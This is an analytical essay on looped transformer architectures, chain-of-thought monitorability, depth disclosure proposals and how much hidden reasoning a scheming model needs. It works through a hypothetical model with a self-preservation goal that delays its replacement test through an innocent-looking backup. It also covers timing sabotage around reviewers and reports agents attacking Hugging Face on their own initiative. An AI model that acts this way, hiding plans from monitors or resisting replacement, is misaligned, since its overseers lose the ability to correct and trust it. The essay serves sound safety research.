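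OpenAI also measured controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought. Between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%. Controllability increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the difference, and it found that controllability rises with the ability to work without a chain of thought.

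The system card makes this statement only about controllability, not about monitorability as a whole. Gizmodo reports that Korbak believes monitorability itself fell because the models are more intelligent, rather than because their architecture changed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company is still investigating the findings.

### Whether depth could explain the decline

Redwood Research calls the cause of Astra's improvement unclear but considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant contributor. A rough calculation supports this. The UK AI Security Institute estimates Astra's horizon for mathematics without written reasoning at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, an increase of 8.6 times, or 3.1 doublings. In Gould and colleagues' experiments with open models, each doubling of the horizon went with about 1.3 times as many layers.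 At that rate, an improvement as large as Astra's would go with about 2.3 times as many layers (1.3 to the power of 3.1). This is in line with Sheffield and colleagues' estimate that Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models.

The match is weak evidence, though. Open models with more layers usually have more parameters too, and the researchers have little confidence in the figure of 1.3. A looped layer reuses existing weights, so it probably adds less than a new layer would. The institute warns that Astra's training data may have included some of the mathematics problems, which would inflate its horizon. Pachocki gave only a range for Astra's depth, and Astra might be barely deeper than earlier models.

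Training alone can also teach a model to do in one forward pass what it used to write out in several steps. This would explain Astra's short and empty chains just as well as extra loops would.

OpenAI could distinguish between the two explanations by training otherwise identical smaller models with and without loops and comparing how much a monitor can learn from their reasoning. Running one model with different numbers of loops would take less compute, but the results would be harder to interpret because a model may do badly at a loop count that was rare in its training.

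If Korbak is right, the outlook is worse in one respect than if loops were the cause, because a company can decide not to add loops but is unlikely to stop making its models more capable.

### Alarm about the next step

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind Redwood's depth measure, wrote that the news report, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He expected the natural next step to be more and more opaque reasoning, until a model reasoned almost entirely in vectors. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, was extremely concerned because OpenAI could now greatly increase the number of loops. Both were worried about what the architecture could lead to, so their objections don't depend on Astra itself being hard to read.

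Kahn found the same concern among several other safety experts, who feared that competitors would follow OpenAI's precedent and go further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Investigators could reconstruct the attack largely because they could read the agents' chains of thought.

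A more moderate view is that only total depth matters, whether it comes from loops or from extra layers. In Astral Codex Ten's account, Pachocki replied that companies had been adding layers for years and hardly anyone had objected. The reply reassured some early critics. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had called the report very bad if true, but called it great news once he heard how small the increase in depth was.

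However, a looped model is easier to deepen than an ordinary model of the same depth. To make an ordinary model deeper, a developer has to run the extra layers throughout training, and can't add more afterwards without further training. With loops, the developer can do most of the training at a low loop count and raise it later, perhaps with a little fine-tuning. So if models keep improving as the number of loops goes up, someone can accept that Astra is only modestly deeper than GPT-4 and still share Greenblatt's and Shlegeris's concern.

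### Whether many loops pay

Published models give mixed evidence on this. Huginn, a 2025 model with 3.5 billion parameters, ran an average of 32 loops in training and could make use of 64 when answering, although it had rarely run that many in training. Ouro, also from 2025, used four. Loopie, released in July 2026 and apparently the largest of the three at 20 billion parameters, uses two. These counts come from an AI-compiled literature summary, so they deserve some caution.

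The number of loops in these models has fallen over time, probably because each loop takes as much computation as running the same layers for another token. For a long time, researchers found that with the same total computation, a model with N times the parameters did better than one with N times the loops. Loopie's developers say their result overcomes this, but only for two loops. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about use, that a model with a fixed amount of computation can write fewer tokens if it uses more on each one.

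Training may also become unstable. In tests with 318 million parameters, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary looped transformers got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. A modified version trained with up to 12 loops, but its performance became unpredictable when it ran more loops than it had trained with. Saunshi and colleagues (2025) also reached 12 loops, and accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the effective depth. If that pattern holds, each doubling of the loops adds about the same amount of accuracy but requires twice the computation. Their models had four layers, so 12 loops made them only as deep as the invented model is without looping.

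With Huginn's average of 32 loops, the invented model would perform 32 × 288 = 9,216 heavy operations before each token, just below the limit of 10,000 in *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*. With 64 loops, it would perform 18,432 and no longer count as having text bottlenecks. Fabien Roger's original limit of 100,000 would allow 347 loops. At two to four loops, a model stays far below both limits. Nobody outside the companies knows whether dozens of loops would improve a model of Astra's size enough to justify the extra compute, and the published experiments are too small to settle the question.

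A model that can run extra loops may not use them much. In informal tests of a 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model, which can give an answer after any loop, more than 95% of tokens were the same regardless of which loop produced them. The tokens that differed often changed only the phrasing. A developer could record the token that the model would have produced after each loop and show it to a monitor. This would reveal where the extra loops changed the output, but often not why, since the vectors that pass between loops hold far more information than one token.

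### Proposals for disclosing depth

Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is hard to use because OpenAI keeps that model's architecture secret too. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies report depth in a form that outsiders can check. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Ideally, each company would give the greatest depth in regular use and the depth of its typical models, comparing each with an open model's depth.

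Redwood Research suggests that outside verifiers could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements, without necessarily seeing the architecture. Companies would also publish a policy explaining which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would convince them that such an architecture doesn't reduce monitorability, and how they would weigh performance against monitorability.

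Alongside depth, or instead of it, companies could track how much a new method improves a model's results without written reasoning and compare this with the improvement in the model's overall ability. If results without written reasoning improved much faster than past models would suggest, the method would deserve scrutiny whatever its architecture. This comparison would be useful for Astra, whose capability and depth seem to have increased together.

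The industry has accepted part of the principle. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, "all else equal", until other ways of inspecting models provide similar insight. That condition excludes cases where the alternative is faster or cheaper, so the advice leaves open how much performance a company should give up. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, but as Gizmodo notes, the system card doesn't define the limit.

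Depth figures would also miss some communication between models. If several agents shared parts of their key-value caches, they could exchange information that nobody can read, and their combined depth would hardly increase. Redwood Research therefore asks companies to state separately whether their agents exchange vectors and whether any shared memory consists of vectors.

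## What unread reasoning would give a model that wants to plan unobserved

An overseer who knows how many operations a model can perform between readable steps still has to judge whether those operations are enough to form a harmful plan. Scheming takes several kinds of thinking, some of which need serial depth, some memory from one token to the next, and some hardly any of either.

An ordinary transformer can hold a lot of unread information in its key-value cache, but it can do little serial reasoning that no one can read. An intention that the invented model forms in one of its upper layers stays available for the rest of the text, but the model can't extend the reasoning beyond its 48 layers unless it writes something down.

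### Five kinds of thinking

| Kind of thinking | Serial depth | Memory across steps | Must an ordinary model write it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a goal | Almost none | None, if the goal is in the weights | No |
| Noticing that a situation bears on the goal | Little, unless overseers set traps | Little, because the clues are in the text | Usually not |
| Predicting how overseers will respond | Grows with each move and countermove | Needed for long chains | Only if the chain outgrows one pass |
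| Choosing an act | Grows with the number of steps that depend on one another | Needed for long plans | Only if the calculation outgrows one pass |
| Staying consistent over many steps | Little at each step | A great deal | The false story, but not the reasons for it |

A model trained to write polite replies doesn't have to write "be polite" before each one, and a hidden goal could work the same way. The weights are the same in every forward pass, so a goal stored in them can influence each token without being written in earlier tokens.

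Noticing an opportunity is mostly parallel work. Attention can compare the current text with thousands of earlier tokens at once, so finding an email about a planned shutdown takes few steps. In the tests without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra had its longest horizon on detecting sabotage in records, a task of this kind, and one of its shortest on a planning puzzle. Noticing becomes harder if overseers plant false opportunities, because the model must also work out whether each opportunity is real. Carlsmith compares the model's position to living in a surveillance state where the police constantly try to trick people into breaking the law and control much of what they get to see.

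Predicting a familiar response, such as "the engineer will check the log", may take a single act of recall. Predicting that the engineer will then find the log suspiciously tidy and compare it with a backup requires a longer chain of predictions, each depending on the one before.

Human liars have to work to stay consistent. In Carlsmith's example, an innocent person can remember what they did on the night of the murder, but the murderer has to invent a story and keep it free of contradictions. A language model has an advantage over the murderer within a conversation, because its earlier statements stay in its context and it can consult them at every step. Between conversations, it has to keep notes that people can read, follow a rule stored in its weights, or use a vector memory if the developer has given it one.

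### Twelve inferences in a row

Suppose the invented model looks after a company's servers and has a hidden goal of staying in use. An email announces a test on Friday, after which a newer model may replace it. The model makes six inferences about what this means:

1. The newer model would take over these servers.
2. The company would then switch the old model off.
3. That would defeat the goal.
4. The company will decide after Friday's test.
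5. Without a result, it would postpone the decision.
6. So the test shouldn't finish on Friday.

It makes six more about what to do:

7. Cancelling the test would prevent it from finishing.
8. The log would record the cancellation.
9. An engineer would ask about it.
10. So the delay needs an innocent cause.
11. A long backup would hold up the test.
12. So the backup should start on Friday morning.

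We assume that each inference takes eight layers and needs the result of the one before. The number eight is made up, but it isn't unreasonable, because when LLaMA 3 8B answered two-step questions correctly, the intermediate name first appeared at about layer 9.

The first six inferences take 6 × 8 = 48 layers, so an ordinary model reaches the sixth conclusion in the last layer of its first pass. At the next position it can repeat these inferences, but it has no layers left for the seventh. To continue, it has to write a token that conveys the sixth conclusion, such as "delay". The next pass starts from this token and reaches the backup by layer 48.

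If the model runs its layers twice per token, it has 96 layers in a row and can make all twelve inferences before it writes anything, so the first relevant words it writes are the instruction to start a backup. With latent feedback, the model needs two passes, but the vector it feeds back carries the sixth conclusion from the first pass to the second. The token it writes between them can therefore be about something else, such as routine maintenance.

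The table gives the number of times the model has to pass an intermediate conclusion through a token:

| Inferences in a row | Ordinary model | Two loops | Latent feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| 600 | 99 | 49 | 0 |

Looping twice therefore hides short plans completely and roughly halves the written traces of long ones. Latent feedback can hide plans of any length, at least in principle. (As *recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* warns, some looped designs could also carry hidden reasoning from token to token, depending on what they store in the cache.)

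These are the fewest tokens the model could use, and a reader might learn very little from them. If the model is choosing among six ways of dealing with the email, 2.6 bits are enough to identify its choice. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) distinguishes three forms of scheming reasoning by how easily an overseer can detect them. The reasoning is visible if the model writes "delay the test so that I stay in use", obfuscated if it conveys the same conclusion through an odd choice of words, and hidden if it writes nothing. The narrow channel prevents an ordinary model from hiding twelve inferences, but only the model's habit of using words as people do prevents it from obfuscating them.

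The result also depends on how many of the inferences have to wait for earlier ones. The model could work out that the log records cancellations while it is still working out what the email means. If the twelve inferences formed two separate chains of five, followed by two that combined their results, the longest chain would have seven inferences and take 56 layers, only eight more than an ordinary pass allows. If each inference took four layers, an ordinary model could make all twelve without writing anything, even if each depended on the one before.

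### Planning when outcomes are uncertain

There is a mathematical reason to think some planning can't be spread out in this way. In a Markov decision process, a planner moves between situations, called states. In each state it chooses an action, which may bring a reward and, together with chance, determines the next state. The best plan specifies, for every state, the action that leads to the highest expected total reward.

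Suppose a plotter has three days to slip a flaw into a program and can try only once. A careful reviewer is on duty on about half of the days, at random. An attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.2 if the reviewer is there and 0.7 if not. The plotter can find the best plan by working backwards:

- On the third day there is nothing to wait for, so the chance of success is 0.2 or 0.7, which averages 0.45.
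- On the second day, waiting is worth 0.45. If the reviewer is there, waiting beats trying (0.45 against 0.2). If not, trying is better (0.7 against 0.45). The average is (0.45 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.575.
- On the first day, waiting is worth 0.575. The plotter should again wait if the reviewer is there and try if not, which gives an overall chance of about 0.64.

In general, the value V of a state *s* at time *t* is

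V(*s*, *t*) = max over acts *a* of [ reward(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × V(*s*′, *t* + 1) ]

where P is the probability that the act leads to state *s*′. Each day's values need the next day's, so 1,000 days take 1,000 rounds of calculation.

If the outcome of every act were certain, planning would be much easier to do in parallel. A circuit could find the best one-day route between every pair of states, join these into the best two-day routes, then into four-day routes, and cover 1,000 days in ten rounds. This is the halving trick that worked for the five cups. When outcomes depend on chance, a plan for the first half leads to a mixture of end states, and the best mixture depends on values from the second half. The circuit would have to keep track of every mixture that some plan could produce, and there are far too many.

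Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that a fast parallel method for solving Markov decision processes would yield one for every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists think that no such general method exists, so a fast parallel method for Markov decision processes is unlikely to be found. Brown-Cohen and colleagues doubt that a model can do this kind of planning in a single forward pass because of this result.

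The theorem is about the hardest cases of a problem that grows without limit, so it has little bearing on the plotter's three-day problem. The plotter can skip the calculation and follow a simple rule: try on the first day the reviewer is absent, or on the last day if the reviewer is never absent. The same rule is best for 1,000 days, and applying it takes almost no serial depth. Many everyday plans may have a shortcut like this. The theorem is also about finding the best plan, and a plotter needs only one that is good enough.

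The theorem also doesn't cover plans that a model has already learned. Finding the plotter's rule took a calculation, but training could find the rule over thousands of updates and store it in the weights.

It also doesn't give a number of operations at which planning becomes possible. "Low depth" means depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For the invented model's context of 100,000 tokens, that logarithm is about 17, and one forward pass has a depth of up to 3,936, more than 230 times as much. A pass might therefore have ample depth for a plan of realistic size. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) addresses the more practical question of how long a context a transformer of a given depth can handle for different problems. An overseer would need this kind of answer for planning problems.

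Real plots can also be harder than the theorem's version, in which the planner always knows the current state. A scheming model usually can't tell whether a reviewer has become suspicious, and planning with hidden information is generally harder. So the theorem makes it plausible that elaborate plans against attentive people need long serial reasoning, but it doesn't rule out a short plan that works.

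### Carlsmith's estimate of the extra reasoning

Carlsmith argues that a schemer has to do extra reasoning of some kind, though he doesn't claim that it has to reason in words. It has to decide to do well in training and check for a chance to escape or seize power. It may also undermine its overseers in the meantime, for example by sabotaging safety research, and then it has to avoid getting caught.

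The people most worried about scheming tend to think that all three are easy for a capable model. Carlsmith finds this plausible for the decision, less so for the checks, and even less for sabotage, at least if the model is only somewhat better than people. He points out that a spy on the Manhattan Project could behave like any other employee if he merely pretended to be loyal, but not if he sabotaged the work.

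The decision also has to be made only once. Carlsmith suggests that a model could "cache" the conclusion that it should do well in training instead of deriving it each time. The checks have to be repeated because circumstances change. A model that checks too rarely may miss its chance, and one that checks too often has less capacity left for its task, which training would penalise.

By his rough estimate, deciding to play along uses about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into the task. This assumes that the model has 1,000 layers, performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input, and needs at least ten of them to decide.

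Whether this fits into the invented model depends on what counts as a step. If Carlsmith's ten steps are single operations, they take up about 0.25% of a pass with a depth of 3,936. If each step is an inference that takes eight layers, the ten need 80 layers. That is 1.7 passes of an ordinary model, which would have to write something down between passes. The two readings differ by a factor of more than 600. Carlsmith calls his own calculation "very initial and hazy" and says he isn't sure how it applies to models with more recurrent processing, or to models that can do the extra reasoning alongside their normal work.

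Korbak and colleagues expect the most severe harms to require long written reasoning, but add that the text may show only the harmless part of that reasoning. In the server example, the model would need to write at most one token for the twelve inferences about the email, among all the tokens about routine maintenance.

Part of their reassurance also no longer holds. In July 2025 they thought the AI systems of the time probably couldn't carry out a sophisticated cyberattack, even without safety measures, but a year later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

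### Roger's limit and Irving's objection

Fabien Roger's limit of 100,000 serial operations comes from *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, a forecasting question. He wanted to know whether the first AI systems to speed up AI progress thirtyfold would still think mainly in text, because some safety research would be much less useful if they didn't. Roger meant the limit to separate two kinds of architecture and didn't propose it as a safe amount of hidden reasoning.

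Roger's limit of 100,000 serial operations would give a model ample room to plan unobserved. He counts two heavy operations for the attention part of a layer and two for the feed-forward part, so an inference of eight layers takes 32. A model could therefore make 3,125 inferences in a row without text, and the plan to delay Friday's test needs twelve. Even the stricter limit of 10,000 in *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* would allow 312. Roger also compares his limit with the human brain. If a neuron takes a millisecond to process a signal and fire, the brain can do 100,000 serial operations in 1 minute and 40 seconds. The comparison is loose, since a neuron does much less than a matrix multiplication, but most people can decide to tell a lie in far less time.

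Geoffrey Irving, one of Korbak's co-authors, rejects limits of this size. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes him as predicting that OpenAI would defend looped transformers by saying that they still emit a token every once in a while, with only a low-depth circuit in between. He calls this a bad argument. The circuit complexity experts he has asked so far agree that a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low. If the depth is in the hundreds, he writes, "this is a fake bound". He compares it to announcing that a company monitors the chain of thought without giving the monitor's error rate.

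Irving doesn't mention Roger. The post's author, who also wrote *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, applies the objection to Roger's definition. The author assumes that Irving means hundreds of layers, because existing models already perform more than a hundred operations in a row.

The example of the five cups shows why the experts would say this. If 17 rounds of merging are enough for 100,000 instructions, several hundred rounds allow very large calculations. If Irving means layers, the objection also applies to ordinary models. The leading ones probably have around 100 layers, which is close to the range where he thinks limiting depth gives no real protection.

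However, experts on circuits ask what the best possible circuit of a given depth could do, and training may not find that circuit. Without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra can do a great deal but still fails many puzzles that take people a few minutes. So Irving is right that no one can infer safety from a depth in the hundreds, but the limit may still affect the models people actually train. The only way to measure that effect is to test what a model does without text. The objection is still enough to reject 100,000 heavy operations as a safety limit.

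### Plans that need little thought

A model could also scheme without much reasoning at the time. If training had left it with a rule to misbehave when no reviewer was on duty, it would only have to recognise that situation, which an ordinary model can do in one forward pass.

Carlsmith's remarks about caching point to a limit on this advantage. Once the conclusion "do well in training" produces good behaviour by itself, training may fix that conclusion in place and remove the goal that led to it. The model would then behave well out of habit. To be dangerous, the habit would also have to include betrayal, which training would penalise whenever it lowered the model's score.

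Habits also work best in situations like the ones that produced them. If a company introduces a new kind of review, a rule about the old reviewers may no longer help, and the model has to think again. In the discussion below *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, the author argues that a model without enough depth to do this internally would have to put its reasoning into words, however it learned the relevant facts. The exception would be a model that had read a complete strategy for defeating the latest safety measures. The author hopes that nobody will publish one where a misaligned model could find it.

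Some harmful acts, such as leaving a password unprotected, need little planning. The bottleneck doesn't protect against them, and loops or feedback would add little to the danger.

A model might also use a short stretch of hidden reasoning to gain room for more. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* revises its author's earlier view that a model would need elaborate unwritten reasoning about its monitors and its company before it could get round them. After the attack on Hugging Face, the author thinks a model may need only a first move that gains it more room to think unread. OpenAI's agents weren't trying to get past a monitor in that attack, so the attack supports this estimate only indirectly. The author guesses that twice GPT-4's depth isn't enough to devise a robust first move, but that 10 or 20 times might be. If the invented model stood in for GPT-4, that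 would mean 12 inferences before each token at twice the depth, and 60 to 120 at 10 to 20 times.

This guess makes depth matter more than a comparison with long plans would suggest. If harm required hundreds of inferences, a model with two or three loops would still have to write most of them down. But if a few dozen are enough to gain more unread reasoning, a modest number of loops could let the model make them without writing them down, and the full length of the plan would hardly matter.

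### What overseers can still see

A model with latent feedback still has to act through tokens, so the text bottleneck remains between it and the outside world. The model can plan in vectors how to delay Friday's test, but to start the backup it must write a command, and the company can log every command and check it before it runs.

Unread reasoning helps such a model more when the act itself looks ordinary. Deleting a customer's files looks bad whatever the reason. But starting a backup on Friday morning looks like routine work, and only the model's reasoning would show that it did so to delay a test. Korbak and colleagues report that monitors can catch more misbehaviour when they read the reasoning as well as the actions. Both kinds of monitor still miss some misbehaviour.

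An overseer can respond without proving bad intentions. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if it is easy to have the model try again. The company could hold back any command that affects Friday's test and ask for a different schedule, without finding out why the model chose the first one. This works for actions that can easily be replaced, but it is less practical for a research result that took the model a month.

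A schemer's actions reveal least while it waits for an opportunity. As Carlsmith notes, a schemer that never sabotages anything before its big opportunity can behave exactly like a model that only cares about doing well in training. Its reasoning might still reveal it, because it has to keep checking for opportunities. But each check may be short enough to fit in one forward pass, in which case even a model that has to write out its longer reasoning can wait unobserved. Unread reasoning would help a schemer most during sabotage, when it has to plan several steps, avoid attention and keep its excuses consistent while people watch the results.

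### Opportunity and motive

Feeding a hidden state back to the first layer lets a model use more of its own results, whether it is solving an equation or plotting. If people can't read this reasoning, the model has a new opportunity to scheme, but the change doesn't give it a reason to do so.

Carlsmith's case for expecting scheming rests on three conditions, none of which concerns the width of the channel between tokens. A model would have to understand that it is in training, have a goal that reaches beyond the current task, and conclude that good results are a way to gain power for that goal. His main worry is that many different goals would lead to this conclusion, so training could easily produce one of them. In 2023 he put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a coherently goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than people, aware of its situation, and trained by the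 usual methods of the time.

Researchers can test motive and opportunity separately. *SchemeArena* examines both the conditions under which agents scheme unprompted and what enables them to succeed when given guidance. A wider channel could make a model much better at guided scheming even if it still never schemed unprompted.

A wider channel might affect motives indirectly in two ways. One follows from Carlsmith's argument that the extra reasoning involved in scheming is a handicap. If it takes computation away from the task, training should favour models that don't scheme. A model that could derive its conclusions once and pass them on in vectors would use less computation on them, which would reduce the handicap. But the handicap was already small, at 0.1% of the computation in his example, and he thinks other influences on training could easily drown it out. Reducing it is therefore a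 weak reason to expect more scheming.

The loss of early warnings seems more important. Korbak and colleagues observe that when models pretend to have goals people approve of, their chains of thought often show it, even if the models do nothing wrong. Developers who see this can change the training. If the same reasoning took place in vectors, a bad motive could survive until the model acted on it, so more models might have something to hide, even though reasoning in vectors hadn't given them the motive. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* suggests that developers might train another model to translate unreadable reasoning into text. But the translation could be wrong or incomplete without affecting the original model's work, whereas a model has to calculate with the results it writes in its own chain of thought and so has a reason to get them right.
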